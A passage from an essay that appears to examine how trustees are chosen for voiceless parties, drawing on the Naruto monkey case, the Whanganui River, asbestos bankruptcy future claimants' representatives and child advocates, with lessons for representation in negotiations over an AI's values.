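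By then PETA had tried to end the case. A hearing in July 2017 went badly for it, and two months later it settled with Slater, who agreed to give a quarter of his future earnings from the pictures to charities protecting the macaques' habitat. PETA and Slater then asked the court to dismiss the appeal and erase the lower court's judgment, but the judges refused. They noted that Naruto wasn't a party to the settlement. They also said PETA appeared to have abandoned his claims to avoid a precedent that would hurt its own interests, and seemed to be using him as a pawn for its ideology.

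This criticism is a little unfair to the settlement. Money for the macaque's habitat was probably the best result anyone could have obtained for him, since he needs a forest and has no use for royalties. The problem is that PETA chose the client, the claim and the terms of the deal, and nobody could have dismissed PETA if it had chosen badly. Goetschel also had his own convictions, but the government had appointed him and the criminal law determined what he could ask for.

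The court's relationship test would be hard to apply in an AI value negotiation. It suits a single child or patient, whom a friend can know, but nobody can have a significant relationship with each of several billion hens or with everyone who will be alive in 2150. For groups of that size, an appointing body could instead ask for a record of work with some of the animals concerned, a requirement Engelhardt could have met.

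### Two nominators for the Whanganui River

In New Zealand, the representative's relationship with the represented party is much easier to establish. The Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017 made the Whanganui River a legal person and settled a dispute between the Crown (the state) and local Māori tribes that dated back to the nineteenth century. The tribes regard the river as an ancestor, so their claim to speak for it rests on kinship and long residence and doesn't require expertise in hydrology.

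Two people hold the office of Te Pou Tupua, which represents the river. The tribes with interests in the river nominate one and the Crown nominates the other. They then appoint both people jointly, so neither side can install its candidate alone. Both have the same duty to speak for the river and protect its health, so the Crown's nominee does not represent the Crown.

The first pair, who took office in 2017, were Dame Tariana Turia, a former government minister and co-founder of the Māori Party, and Turama Hawira, an adviser and educator. Both were Māori. The Crown could have nominated a civil servant to monitor the tribes' nominee, but it didn't. Joint appointment may have discouraged that, since each side had a reason to suggest someone the other would accept.

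The office has had less power over the river's largest user, a hydroelectric scheme that diverts water from the Whanganui's headwaters, because the Act left existing rights to take water in place. The settlement gave the representatives no power over those rights, so good relations between the nominators can't make up for this.

In a negotiation over an AI's values, animal organisations could nominate one trustee and the developer the other. This would make it hard for the developer to dismiss the pair as fanatics. But if both trustees had to agree before making a demand, the developer's nominee could block anything the developer disliked, and there would be no third trustee to break the tie. The Whanganui arrangement seems to depend on the Crown wanting the settlement to succeed, and a developer that wanted to concede little would choose a different kind of nominee.

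### Seats by quota in Belgium

Belgium's Federal Council for Sustainable Development, which Rose counts among his 25 representatives of future generations, gives seats to many organisations. He says it has 24 voting members and that the number of seats varies by sector.

| Sector | Voting members |
|---|---|
| Employers' associations | 6 |
| Trade unions | 6 |
| Environmental organisations | 3 |
| Development organisations | 3 |
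| Youth organisations | 2 |
| Sectors that Rose doesn't list | 4 |

Another 50 members can't vote, including the King and representatives of science, the regions and every ministry. The government must give reasons if it decides not to follow a recommendation, whereas Luxembourg's similar council can't demand them. In 2022 the Belgian council made 15 recommendations, on subjects ranging from pesticides to an index of how easily products can be repaired.

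Employers and unions hold half of the votes. If the council decided by simple majority, the environmental, development and youth organisations would have 8 of the 13 votes needed. Even if the other four members joined them, they would be one vote short. Any recommendation for people in 2100 would therefore need support from at least one employer or union, whose living members have jobs and profits to protect.

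This is useful for reaching a compromise that the government can't easily ignore, but less useful as a way to appoint a trustee, since nobody on the council speaks only for future people. The employers have their own interests to defend, so the council's members bargain with each other, when the bargaining should be between the trustee and the other parties. A developer could set up an AI council in the same way, with seats for business users, consumer groups, churches and animal charities, and then announce that animals had been represented, even if perhaps only two of its 24 members spoke for them.

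### Whether campaigners make good trustees

Advocates have a strong claim to know and care more than anyone else about the party they speak for. By the end of 2008, TIR's database contained 6,495 cruelty cases that a government department might never have collected. Career campaigners also have a long record of work for animals, which can substitute for shared experience.

The main objection is that an organisation has to survive, and this can conflict with the interests of the animals it represents. If most of its donors own dogs, it has a reason to talk more about dogs and less about broiler chickens. A charity may also prefer a public defeat that brings in new members to a quiet concession that helps animals. The judges made a similar criticism of PETA after it settled, because they thought it was protecting its legal strategy at its client's expense. Vink favours political representation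 for animals, but lists abuse of power by their representatives among the main problems to solve.

An organisation's doctrine can distort its choice of representative as much as its financial interests can. Suppose a developer offers a clause under which its AI would always tell poultry farmers about less painful methods of slaughter. A welfare organisation would probably accept. An organisation that wants to abolish farming might refuse, because the clause would normalise killing chickens. Both positions are sincere, and hens can't say which they prefer. The appointing body would therefore settle the answer when it chose which organisation nominates the representative.

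Supporters of nomination can reply that every nominator has interests. A minister thinks about the next election and a developer about its product. An advocacy group's bias is at least public, and usually more or less in the animals' favour. This is a good defence of a trustee who favours the animals, but not of one who favours the organisation.

The rules can reduce that second kind of bias without excluding advocates. They can let an organisation nominate someone but forbid it to instruct or remove her, and they can limit her to a single long term so that she never needs a second nomination. They can also bar the organisation's own officers. The Israeli law excluded anyone who had been in politics during the previous two years. A similar rule in Zürich would have excluded KKT's co-president in 2007, although he was probably the lawyer who knew the subject best. Trinkler's appointment suggests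 that such a rule doesn't always sacrifice so much expertise, since as a former chief prosecutor he knew how cruelty cases fail, and he didn't owe his career to an animal charity.

### Who decides which organisations count

Whoever decides which organisations may nominate a trustee indirectly chooses the trustee. The canton of Zürich also has an animal-protection commission, and the farmers' association nominates one of the commission's members. When a cattle dealer resigned from that seat, the association proposed the head of its advisory team, according to the Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich's *Kantonale Tierschutzkommission (Amtsdauer 2019–2023, Ersatzwahl)* (2020). Farmers have a reasonable claim to a seat on a commission that advises on farms. But if the law on the advocate had used the phrase "organisations concerned with animals", farmers could have claimed a part in choosing him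 too.

Dobson's plan to let the environmental movement elect representatives raised the same question about individual voters. Organisations are easier to check than voters, because there are fewer of them and they publish accounts, but they are also easier to fake. A meat company would need thousands of sham members to swing an election, but it could obtain a nomination through one friendly institute with "animal welfare" in its name.

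Recognition also gives the recogniser power over genuine organisations. Suppose an AI developer invites three animal charities to nominate a trustee and reviews the list every year. A charity that publishes a harsh report about the developer may worry about being dropped at the next review. The developer doesn't need to threaten anyone. If it favours organisations it considers "constructive", the others will learn that criticism could lose them their place.

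One way to choose the nominating organisations is to write the criteria before anyone knows which organisations will meet them, and to have someone outside the negotiation apply them. (The United Nations has its own accreditation system, in which governments make the final decision.) The criteria might include a stated purpose of helping the voiceless party, published accounts and no money from the other parties. A minimum age would exclude groups founded for the negotiation, but it would also favour established causes. A ten-year rule might work well for animals but exclude most of the organisations that now campaign for digital minds.

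Another answer is to recognise several organisations that disagree. Saward argues that nobody can observe nature's interests directly, so a democracy should welcome competing accounts of them and test these against one another. He would have proxies for nature sit alongside citizens' juries and local forums. This would protect hens from being represented according to a single doctrine. In a negotiation, however, someone eventually has to accept or reject the terms. If three trustees for animals want different things, the other parties can make a deal with whichever one asks for least and claim the animals' consent.

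The organisations could instead compete before the appointment. Each recognised group would put forward one candidate, and a jury drawn by lot would question them all and choose one. A welfare charity and an abolitionist group would then have to defend their views to people who belong to neither, and the winner would owe her seat to the jury. The recogniser would still control which groups could enter, but would gain much less by admitting one compliant organisation if the jury could choose another group's candidate.

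## The court-appointed negotiator for future asbestos victims

In American asbestos bankruptcies, a judge appoints someone to negotiate for people who will later fall ill from the company's products. Most of the trustees described so far advise a government, vote in a parliament or go to court, but this one bargains with the company, its insurers and people who are already ill, over money that won't cover all the claims. Asbestos disease can take forty years to appear, so many of the future victims don't know they are at risk. Some may not have been born when the company files for bankruptcy, as the law professor Tung points out in *The Future Claims Representative in Mass Tort Bankruptcy*.

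American lawyers call the negotiator for future asbestos victims the future claimants' representative. The job is the closest working precedent for a trustee in an AI value negotiation, because in both cases parties with opposed interests have to reach a single agreement that will limit the rights of a group that can't attend.

### The trust and the order that protects the company

Johns-Manville, once the dominant American producer of asbestos, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. A company in this position normally negotiates a plan with its creditors that sets out how much each will get. Once a court confirms the plan, the company carries on without its old debts. But many of Johns-Manville's victims weren't ill yet and so couldn't take part. If the plan ignored them, they could sue the company afterwards, and few lenders would want to finance a business that faced decades of lawsuits.

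According to the appeals judge Krause (2022), in *In re Imerys Talc America, Inc*, the Johns-Manville bankruptcy introduced a new arrangement to solve this. A trust would compensate both present and future victims, and a court order would stop them from suing the company. Lawyers call the order a channeling injunction because it channels all the claims to the trust. Congress wrote the arrangement into the Bankruptcy Code in 1994, as section 524(g). The steps are roughly these:

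1. The company creates a trust that takes over its asbestos liabilities, and funds it at least partly with its own shares or debt. Insurance money often goes in too.
2. The judge appoints a representative for future claimants.
3. The representative, the company, the insurers, the people already ill and the other creditors negotiate how much the trust will get and what proof it will demand from claimants.
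4. People with current asbestos claims vote on the plan. At least 75% of those voting must approve it.
5. The court checks that the trust should be able to pay similar present and future claims in much the same way, and that the injunction is fair to future claimants. It can then issue the injunction, which may also protect insurers that have contributed.

The injunction is valid only if the court has appointed a representative. Constitutional due process normally requires a court to give someone a chance to be heard before taking away her right to sue. A notice in the newspaper is little use to a woman who doesn't know that she inhaled asbestos as a child, so the law gives her a negotiator instead. Without one, she could still sue the company, and it would have paid for a trust without getting the protection it wanted.

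This makes the post hard to leave empty. A company with no one to negotiate with on behalf of future victims loses the main thing it hoped to get from bankruptcy, whereas the Knesset lost nothing when it failed to replace Shoham.

But future victims get a representative only when somebody else needs them to have one. Tung describes a case where the company was closing down and so had no business to protect from later lawsuits. A lawyer, Gene Locks, asked to represent the future victims, but the company and the committee of present victims opposed him. The court declined to recognise future victims as creditors, and they received nothing.

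The future claimants in the bankruptcy of Piper Aircraft were luckier. A possible buyer wanted protection from later lawsuits, so the court appointed a representative for them. The company and its creditors then decided they could find a buyer without dealing with future claims, but by then they couldn't remove the representative, so the plan had to provide for the future claimants.

If the parties negotiating an AI's values could not adopt clauses while a trustee's seat was empty, an impatient developer would likewise push to get the seat filled, but the rule would give the developer no reason to want a good trustee.

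### Why present and future victims want different terms

Current and future victims claim money from the same trust at different times. As Krause explains, people who are already ill will be paid before the trust runs out, so they lose little if it also pays fraudulent claims. They may prefer lenient checks, which are quicker. People who will fall ill in twenty years need strict checks and modest early payments, or nothing will be left for them.

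The two groups can also disagree about how many people will fall ill. In the bankruptcy of A.H. Robins, which made the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, five experts' estimates of the total value of the claims ranged from $800 million to $7 billion. A low estimate leaves more money for almost everyone in the negotiation, so the representative has to argue for a higher one on behalf of people whose illnesses are still only a forecast.

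The representative has no vote on the plan. Only people with current claims vote, usually through their lawyers, and the company needs 75% of their votes. McGovern (2003) estimated in *Asbestos Legislation II* that about 25 lawyers served on the committees representing these claimants, and that between seven and fifteen of them could speak for the rest. The legal scholar Brown argues in *Section 524(g) Without Compromise* that a small group of law firms can in effect veto any plan. The representative can hire experts, object to the plan and appeal. Brown expects a judge to find it hard to confirm a plan over a well-reasoned objection from the representative, so the representative has some leverage if he is willing to use it.

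The negotiator can also rely on the rule that the trust must treat similar present and future claims alike. If the plan pays people with lung cancer 30% of their claims this year and leaves enough to pay only 10% later, he can point to the figures and the judge can check them. A trustee in a negotiation over an AI's values would have no such measure, because nobody can say what percentage of hens' interests a clause satisfies or whether the human parties got the same percentage.

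### How Imerys's candidate became the court's

Imerys mined and sold talc, which other manufacturers used in their products. By early 2019 more than 14,000 people had sued it, and it could no longer afford to fight their claims.

In late 2018, months before filing for bankruptcy, Imerys hired James Patton as the proposed representative of future claimants. Patton was a partner at the law firm Young Conaway and had worked on such bankruptcies for decades. Under his contract, Imerys would pay him, but his "sole responsibility and loyalty" was to the future claimants. The engagement would end when Imerys filed, and Imerys would then suggest him to the judge. He hired his own firm as his lawyers.

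Companies often start early like this because a plan the parties have already negotiated gets through court faster. But starting early meant that Imerys picked the person it would bargain with, and bargained with him for months before a judge asked whether he was suitable.

Imerys filed for bankruptcy in February 2019 and asked the court to appoint Patton. Five insurers objected that his earlier work for the company cast doubt on his independence. The US Trustee also objected. Despite the title, this is an official of the Justice Department's bankruptcy programme who doesn't represent the victims. The US Trustee said the judge should give no weight to the company's preference and should hold a hearing to consider a wider field of candidates.

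In May the bankruptcy judge ruled that Patton's work before the filing did not in itself make him dependent on Imerys. But she was worried because his papers showed that his firm, Young Conaway, had also been representing insurance companies in a long-running case about who should pay for asbestos injuries. Two of those companies had insured Imerys, so the firm had clients on the opposing side of the negotiations.

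Patton had mentioned this work in his first declaration, and the insurers had not objected. The lawyer who cross-examined him for the insurers was involved in the same case. The judge ordered Patton to disclose more. Patton explained that his firm, Young Conaway, had set up an internal barrier between its insurance work and his team. He also explained that the two insurers had signed a waiver when they hired the firm, accepting that it might act against them in bankruptcies of this kind.

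The insurers objected to the conflict only then, two months after the deadline. The judge found their objection "confusing and largely irrelevant" but considered it anyway. She appointed Patton on 3 June 2019. A district court upheld her decision, and the insurers appealed again.

### The standard the appeals court set in 2022

Section 524(g) sets no criteria for choosing the representative. Several courts had required only that he be "disinterested", which in bankruptcy law means roughly that he isn't a creditor, shareholder or recent employee of the company and has no interest seriously opposed to those of its creditors.

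Krause and her two colleagues decided this was not enough. The representative must be independent of the company and the other parties, have undivided loyalty to the future claimants, and be able to advocate effectively for their best interests. Other parts of the Bankruptcy Code require lawyers and accountants to be disinterested, but they serve everyone with a stake in the company and must be impartial, while the representative has to take the future claimants' side. The judges compared the representative to a creditors' committee with one member, since members of such committees owe loyalty to the creditors they represent.

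A clause requiring an AI trustee to be "balanced" or "impartial" would set the standard that the court rejected.

The court raised the standard but found that Patton met it. In its view, whether a conflict of interest disqualifies a candidate depends on the nature of the conflict and how much it matters to the future claimants. Patton had never worked on the insurance case. His firm had billed only a few hours to it since 2016 and none since 2018, and the insurers pointed to no confidential information that might affect his work. The insurers also complained that the firm was acting against its clients, but they had agreed to that in the waiver.

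This is persuasive about the insurance case. But the appeal was about Patton's links to the insurers and did not settle whether a company should get to choose its own opponent. The court declined to prescribe a procedure for appointments and required only that the judge have enough information to assess the candidates. A judge can meet that requirement after hearing from one candidate, proposed by the company.

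### An agent without a principal

Tung criticizes the arrangement by comparing it with the ordinary relationship between a principal and an agent, such as a client and her lawyer. The lawyer will never care about the case quite as much as the client does, so the client protects herself by choosing the lawyer, agreeing the fee, watching the work and hiring someone else if she is unhappy. Future claimants can do none of this. By the time they fall ill, perhaps thirty years later, hardly any of them will have a reason to investigate how hard their representative bargained.

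Other people therefore have more influence over him, above all the judge. She decides whether to appoint a representative, whom to choose, what powers he has, which advisers he may hire and how much he earns. According to Tung, the case is probably the biggest of her career, the press is watching, and the best result for her reputation is an agreement that saves the company and its jobs, so she may prefer a "safe" representative who accepts that goal.

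Tung supports this with examples from two cases. The judge in the Robins case appointed Stanley Joynes, a young lawyer with apparently no significant experience of bankruptcy. The judge then refused Joynes's request to hire an expert, the Harvard professor Vern Countryman, whose fees would probably have been no more than $50,000. In the bankruptcy of UNR Industries, another asbestos company, the judge made it the representative's "primary task" to tell victims about the proceedings, and required him to ask permission before joining most kinds of litigation.

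In the Johns-Manville case, the representative for future claimants acted as a go-between for the other parties and brokered an agreement. The judge awarded him a bonus equal to his fee. The trust's finances soon showed that the deal was bad for the claimants he represented.

The representative also faces pressure from the other lawyers to agree. The people who work on very large bankruptcies form a small community, expect to deal with each other again and regard agreement as the responsible outcome. A lawyer who holds out for more can usually blame a demanding client, but the representative has no such client, so the others may conclude that he is difficult.

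Tung covers only a few cases and presents the article as a first look at the problem. He also reports a judgement that Joynes served his claimants "admirably" despite his inexperience, and that a committee in another large bankruptcy later hired him. Some representatives will work hard out of professional pride, whoever appoints them. The analysis shows that the system relies heavily on that pride, which is worrying but doesn't prove that representatives have generally let their claimants down.

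### A small circle of repeat appointees

Tung doubted that a representative could expect to be appointed again, because such bankruptcies were rare and judges would avoid anyone who had been too aggressive. The first reason soon looked weaker. McGovern counted about sixty companies that had filed for bankruptcy because of asbestos by 2003, and more than $10 billion in trust for claimants.

There were so many cases that a representative could make a career of the job, which made it important who chose him. The company and the current claimants select the representative, subject to the court's approval. McGovern, who had worked as a court-appointed neutral in several asbestos bankruptcies, wrote that both benefit from a weak one.

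In 2008, Brown wrote that courts usually appointed whomever the company and the current claimants' lawyers had picked. Many bankruptcy plans then gave the representative further paid work with the trust, where he would report to lawyers who were supposed to have been his adversaries. The oil-services company Halliburton paid its representative nearly $5 million before the bankruptcy began. Brown judged that some representatives had fought hard over how much money went into the trust, but that few had forced major changes to terms the claimants' law firms cared about, since those firms could block their next appointment.

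In 2018 and 2019 the US Trustees took up the argument in court. According to *Courts Adopt More Demanding Standards for Appointing Future Claimants' Representatives* (Plevin and Yoon, 2019), they said that a "cottage industry" had developed. In their words, a representative who "'rocks the boat' through aggressive advocacy may not be in the next boat". Plevin and Yoon often act for insurers, who have a financial interest in representatives who insist on strict checks, but the US Trustees have no such interest.

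Few people do this work, and repeat appointments are common. Krause cites a 2010 survey of 29 of the largest trusts, three of them still proposals, in which seven people each represented future claimants at two or more trusts. Patton was serving six trusts at the time of the Imerys dispute. These figures don't show that anyone made concessions to get another appointment. That would be very hard to detect, because a representative who has asked for too little looks much like one who has made a sensible compromise.

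### The case for experience

The US Trustees objected to the company's candidate in four cases decided in early 2019, and lost all four. According to Vulpio's *Garlock Five Years Later*, the Trustees argued that the candidates' experience was a reason to reject them, and the judges disagreed.

The fullest comparison of candidates took place in the bankruptcy of the Fairbanks Company. The company proposed Patton, and the US Trustee proposed three other people. The judge held that anyone with an interest in the case could nominate a candidate and that the company's choice deserved no deference. He then heard all four testify, found them all capable of doing the job, and chose Patton largely because Patton had done it before.

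This is the strongest evidence for the value of experience, because the judge had real alternatives and gave no weight to who had proposed them. A representative has to understand insurance contracts, medical forecasts, company valuations and trusts' rules for paying claims, while bargaining with lawyers who have seen dozens of these deals. Krause adds that excluding everyone whose firm has done related work would probably exclude the most effective candidates.

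In two of the other cases, the judges worried mainly about delay. The company Duro Dyne had engaged Lawrence Fitzpatrick before filing for bankruptcy, and Judge Kaplan thought a replacement would have to hire advisers and study everything again, "only to reach the same point". In the Maremont case, Patton had been at work for over a year.

The argument from delay is weaker than the argument from experience, because the companies created the problem themselves by choosing a representative early and negotiating a plan with him, which made him expensive to replace. Brown suggests judges should sometimes appoint a newcomer anyway. If companies knew a newcomer might review the deal, they would have a reason to offer future claimants better terms from the start.

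Favoring experienced candidates also keeps newcomers out, since people mostly gain that experience by serving as representatives. But a court could draw on the lawyers who have advised earlier representatives, or appoint someone new and pay for a veteran adviser, as Joynes requested. Brown would also ban representatives from working for the trust afterwards. Tung suggests giving the representative a financial stake in what future claimants recover, though most claimants will file long after the representative has stopped work.

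The same problem could easily arise with AI, because few people understand both the models and the needs of a party that can't speak for itself. If developers could choose whom to propose and the first trustees did well, developers would soon be proposing the same few people in every negotiation.

### Appointments in 2025 and 2026

The standard in Krause's opinion binds only the courts in its region, which includes Delaware and New Jersey. The Stephan Co.'s *Joint Motion for Entry of an Order Appointing David Neier* (2026) quotes a passage according to which a bankruptcy judge in Virginia, considering a Ms. Eskin as representative in the Hopeman Brothers case, found in May 2025 that she met the older test of disinterestedness.

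Hopeman's insurers appealed against her appointment. In January 2026 a federal judge dismissed the appeal for lack of standing, according to Mealey's *No Standing For Insurers To Challenge FCR In Hopeman Chapter 11 Case* (2026). The Third Circuit had reached a similar conclusion about four of the six insurers in the Imerys case, who had no connection with the conflict they complained of. The court suspected that they only wanted to delay the plan.

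Courts have good reason to stop insurers from posing as the defenders of people they would rather not pay. But insurers have the money and the motive to examine an appointment closely, and future claimants can't do it for themselves. If courts turn the insurers away, the US Trustee and the judge who makes the appointment have to examine it instead. This worked in the Imerys case, where the judge noticed the conflict before the insurers raised it.

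The Stephan Company, which faced more than 500 lawsuits over talc, filed for bankruptcy in Florida in November 2025. The following March, the company and the committee of current claimants jointly asked the court to appoint David Neier to represent future claimants. According to the motion, he meets both the older test and the stricter one. He would earn $600 an hour, and the company would cover legal claims against him over his work unless a court found gross negligence, wilful misconduct, bad faith or fraud.

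The motion proposes only one candidate, Neier, nominated by the two parties that McGovern said would benefit from a weak representative. Neier has worked for several committees of current asbestos claimants, whose interests conflict most directly with those of future claimants. This doesn't make him a poor choice, and knowing how current claimants argue could be useful. But it shows that a company can nominate someone who isn't one of the usual representatives and still choose a person who has worked for the kinds of parties involved in the negotiation.

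### What early and late claimants received

A mistaken forecast does most harm to the people who claim last. Suppose a trust has $1 billion, the people already ill have claims worth $1 billion, and experts expect another $1 billion in claims later. The trust decides to pay everyone 50%. It gives the first group $500 million and keeps $500 million for the second. If the later claims turn out to be worth $4 billion, the second group will get only 12.5%. With an accurate forecast, everyone would have received 20%. (This ignores investment returns.)

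The Johns-Manville trust failed in this way. Its founders planned to pay 100,000 claims in full, at an average of $25,000 each, or $2.5 billion in total. They had already raised their estimate of the number of claims several times during the bankruptcy, but claims still arrived faster than they had expected, and the trust ran out of assets in less than two years. After six years of litigation it started again, initially paying 10% of each claim's value, or $2,500 on a $25,000 claim.

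Tung quotes the legal scholar Thomas Smith, who wrote that the deal gave 80% of the company's value to current victims and 20% to shareholders. On this account, it left almost nothing for future victims. The representative may seem to be at fault, because shareholders are normally paid last in a bankruptcy and a tougher negotiator would have fought over their 20%.

But the payment rate alone can't show how well he bargained. Nearly everyone had underestimated the number of claims, and even an excellent negotiator can't get more out of a company than it is worth. The alternative to being paid 10% might also have been worse. The bankruptcy judge thought that closing Johns-Manville would leave all future victims without just compensation, and future victims got nothing in the case where Locks tried to represent them.

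The Johns-Manville deal also came before the 1994 law that requires a trust to be able to pay similar claims in much the same way whenever they arrive. McGovern writes that later trusts try to do this by assigning each disease a range of values and, if they can't pay in full, paying all claimants the same percentage. He lists equal terms for current and future claimants among the typical outcomes.

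A plan can promise this without achieving it. Brown notes that other trusts also ran down their assets quickly, and he blames weak checks on claims as well as poor funding. If a trust accepts many doubtful claims in its first years, it may have to cut the percentage it pays on later claims. Isolating the representative's effect would require comparing similar trusts whose representatives differed in independence. Even then, Tung points out that it is hard to say what future claimants should have received, because their legal rights were uncertain.

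Brown proposes keeping all the money in one fund, applying the same standards of proof to everyone, and setting the first payments low enough to leave money for later victims even if claims exceed the forecast. In the example above, a cautious trust might start by paying 20%. If the later claims came to only $1 billion, it could pay the first group another 30% and give the second group 50%. The law expressly allows such supplementary payments, whereas a trust will rarely get back an overpayment.

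A trustee for future people could use the same argument in negotiations over an AI's values. She could accept a cautious clause that the parties may loosen later, and save her strongest objections for clauses that nobody can undo.

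## Court-appointed advocates for children, and children's part in choosing

A child in an American family court can usually meet her representative, whereas a future asbestos victim will probably never meet the person who bargained for her. If the child is old enough, she can tell her representative what she wants and complain if he ignores it. Courts also appoint advocates for enough children that researchers can compare those who had one with those who didn't.

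### Guardians, volunteers and lawyers

When officials suspect that parents have abused or neglected a child, a judge decides whether she should live elsewhere and, later, whether she can go home. Parents would cast their children's votes under proxy voting, but they can hardly speak for the child here, because they are under suspicion. Edwards and Sagatun's *Who Speaks for the Child?* describes how Congress offered states money for child protection if every child in such a case had a guardian ad litem, someone who represents a child's interests in a single case. According to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Representation of Children in Child Abuse and Neglect Proceedings*, the guardian has to learn about the child's situation at first hand and recommend to the court what would be best for her.

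The guardian may be a lawyer or a trained volunteer. Since 1977 many courts have used volunteers known as court-appointed special advocates, or CASAs. Over 900 programmes serve more than 240,000 young people a year, according to *Advancing access to substance use prevention for foster youth through digital innovation*. Local non-profit organisations recruit, screen and train the volunteers and usually match them to cases, and the judge appoints them. The volunteer interviews relatives and teachers, reads the court documents, recommends where the child should live, and checks that agencies carry out the judge's orders.

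The judge largely controls which children get an advocate, while the volunteer organisation controls who serves as one. Volunteers have no fees to protect, unlike the lawyers who make a career of representing future asbestos claimants. But the organisation can do little without appointments, so it has to keep the judges happy. It seems to succeed, as National CASA/GAL, the programmes' national association, cites a survey in which 93% of judges reported a positive overall experience. The survey measures acceptance by the judges, which may differ from acceptance by the children.

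The pool of volunteers is also narrow. NCCPR's *#CASAsoWhite* (2019), a hostile critique from a group that campaigns against removing children needlessly, quotes the association's own figures showing that about 84% of volunteers were white, compared with 44% of foster children. Poorer people are less likely to have the spare time to volunteer, so few volunteers will have the experience of poverty or foster care that Byskov and Hyams's epistemic criterion would favour.

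### A child's wishes and her interests

Suppose a ten-year-old wants to go home to a father who has started drinking again. A guardian who thinks the home is unsafe has to recommend against it, even if he also tells the judge what she wants. A client-directed lawyer, who takes instructions from the child, can try to change her mind in private but has to argue in court for what she wants, as he would for an adult client.

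A guardian who argues for a child's best interests may protect her from a dangerous decision, but she may feel that the one adult who was supposed to be on her side has argued against her. A lawyer who follows her instructions tells the court what she wants, but may help her get something that harms her. This kind of lawyer also can't do much for a baby, who can't instruct anyone.

Many states combine the two roles. In California, the court must normally appoint a lawyer who argues for the child's interests but also tells the judge her wishes, according to the *Review of State Laws* by QIC-ChildRep, a project that studied how to improve children's legal representation. The difference between the roles may also be smaller in practice than in law. For *Guardians Ad Litem and Children's Attorneys in Arizona*, Duchschere, Beck and Stahl interviewed people in both roles and found that they worked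 in similar ways and thought both wishes and interests were important. But these are the advocates' own accounts, and a child whose guardian argued against her wishes might see a bigger difference.

### Why children with advocates can look worse off

Judges tend to give volunteers the harder cases. *Who Gets a CASA?* (Osborne, Lawson and Manrique-Betanzos, 2018) studied 31,371 children who entered care in Texas over two years, of whom 56.1% got an advocate. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of getting an advocate were 2.08 times as high for children in groups of three or more siblings, 1.52 times as high for teenagers, and 1.37 times as high for children who had suffered three or more types of maltreatment.

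This can make a useless advocate look harmful, or hide the benefits of a good one. Suppose the child ends up in a permanent home in 50 of 100 hard cases and 90 of 100 easy ones. Advocates make no difference to either kind, but judges assign them to 80 of the hard cases and 20 of the easy ones.

| | Hard cases | Easy cases | Children who find a permanent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an advocate | 80 | 20 | 40 + 18 = 58 of 100 |
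| Without an advocate | 20 | 80 | 10 + 72 = 82 of 100 |

In this example, advocates appear to reduce a child's chance of success by 24 percentage points, although they have no effect. Researchers can correct for this by inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to children whose treatment was unusual for their kind of case. An easy case with an advocate had a 20% chance of getting one, so it counts five times (1 ÷ 0.2). A hard case with an advocate had an 80% chance, so it counts 1.25 times. When children without advocates are weighted in the same way, both groups have a success rate of 70% and the false effect disappears. This works only if researchers can tell from the records which cases are hard. If a judge assigns an advocate because a child looks frightened in court, and nobody records that, researchers can't adjust for it.

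*The effect of CASA on child Welfare permanency outcomes* applies this method to 31,754 children in Texas. Children with an advocate had significantly lower odds of reaching a permanent home. They had lower odds of returning to their parents. Among children who didn't return, those with an advocate had higher odds of adoption. Among those who were not adopted either, children with an advocate had lower odds of living permanently with relatives under a guardianship.

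NCCPR says that children with advocates were 20% less likely to find a permanent home and 16% less likely to return to their parents. These figures probably describe odds, in which case the change in probability is smaller. If 80% of similar children without an advocate find a permanent home, their odds are 4 to 1. Reducing those odds by 20% gives 3.2 to 1, or a probability of about 76%. A loss of four percentage points would still be disappointing for a programme meant to help children find permanent homes.

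The Texas CASA organisation commissioned and paid for the study, according to NCCPR, so it is hard to accuse the researchers of trying to please their sponsor. LaValle, the head of the Dallas programme, replied that judges, not volunteers, decide these cases. They do, but the study estimates the effect of appointing a volunteer, which includes how judges respond to the volunteer's recommendations. A better defence is that a permanent home isn't always safe, so a careful advocate might rightly delay a child's return. The study doesn't show how often that happened.

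A similar, earlier dispute concerned Caliber Associates' *NCASAA Evaluation Project* (2004), which the national association had commissioned and which compared children with and without volunteers. NCCPR says the study found that volunteers prolonged foster care and spent an average of 4.3 hours a month on a white child's case, compared with 2.67 on a Black child's. The association blamed the poor results on the volunteers' harder caseload.

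Crane, Bailey and colleagues (2023) found more favourable results in *Ohio CASA Evaluation*. They linked child-welfare, Medicaid and CASA records to study children with volunteers in six counties. These children spent less time away from home, returned to their families more often and re-entered care less often than children without volunteers in the same counties. Comparisons with children in counties that had no programme gave mixed results. In cities, white children with volunteers were less likely to return to their families.

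Comparing children within the same county avoids differences between local courts, and some of these children lacked a volunteer only because the programme was full. But Crane and colleagues couldn't rule out that the programmes had chosen cases in ways the records don't show. Together, the Ohio and Texas results suggest that volunteers may help in some places, but they give little reason to assume that a well-meaning advocate improves a child's chances.

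### Experiments with better lawyers

The best evidence comes from Chile, where the government used a lottery to introduce the Mi Abogado ("My Lawyer") programme. *Effects of Enhanced Legal Aid in Child Welfare* (Cooper, Doyle and Hojman, 2023) followed 1,871 children aged 6 to 18 who lived in group homes. The lottery first selected 581 of them, and 51 more two months later. Each child in the programme got a lawyer, a psychologist and a social worker. In the last 12 months of the study, the programme's lawyers took on about 109 cases each, compared with 309 for other children's lawyers.

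Over the next two years, the selected children spent 5.6 more days per quarter living with a family, about a quarter more than the others. Reports that they had committed crimes fell by 30%, and their school attendance rose by three percentage points. Cooper and colleagues found no sign that the children were less safe, though their estimates don't rule out a sizeable increase in harm. The savings on foster care exceeded the programme's cost. The final version, published in 2025, has the same broad conclusions.

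These figures probably understate the programme's effect on a child who takes part, because the researchers compared everyone the lottery selected with everyone it didn't, whether or not they took part. A family-court judge had to accept each new lawyer, and judges soon granted only about 60% of the requests. Many children in the comparison group also joined later. Leaving out the selected children who didn't take part would have let the judges' choices bias the result again.

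American studies of children's lawyers are mostly encouraging but weaker. *Expediting Permanency* (Zinn and Slowriver, 2008) evaluated a legal-aid project in Palm Beach County, Florida. According to Legal Aid Research, the children it represented left care for a permanent home at 1.38 to 1.59 times the rate of other children.

Another experiment randomly assigned lawyers in Washington State and Georgia to receive training and coaching or to carry on as before. QIC-ChildRep's *Research Findings* reports that, in Washington, children with trained lawyers were 40% more likely to find a permanent home within six months. Cooper and colleagues summarise the same experiment, which included 264 lawyers, more cautiously. They say it detected no difference in whether children returned home or were adopted, though for older children in Washington these outcomes came sooner. The training also didn't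 measurably increase how much lawyers argued for the child's wishes. QIC-ChildRep suggests this was because lawyers in Washington were already used to taking instructions from children.

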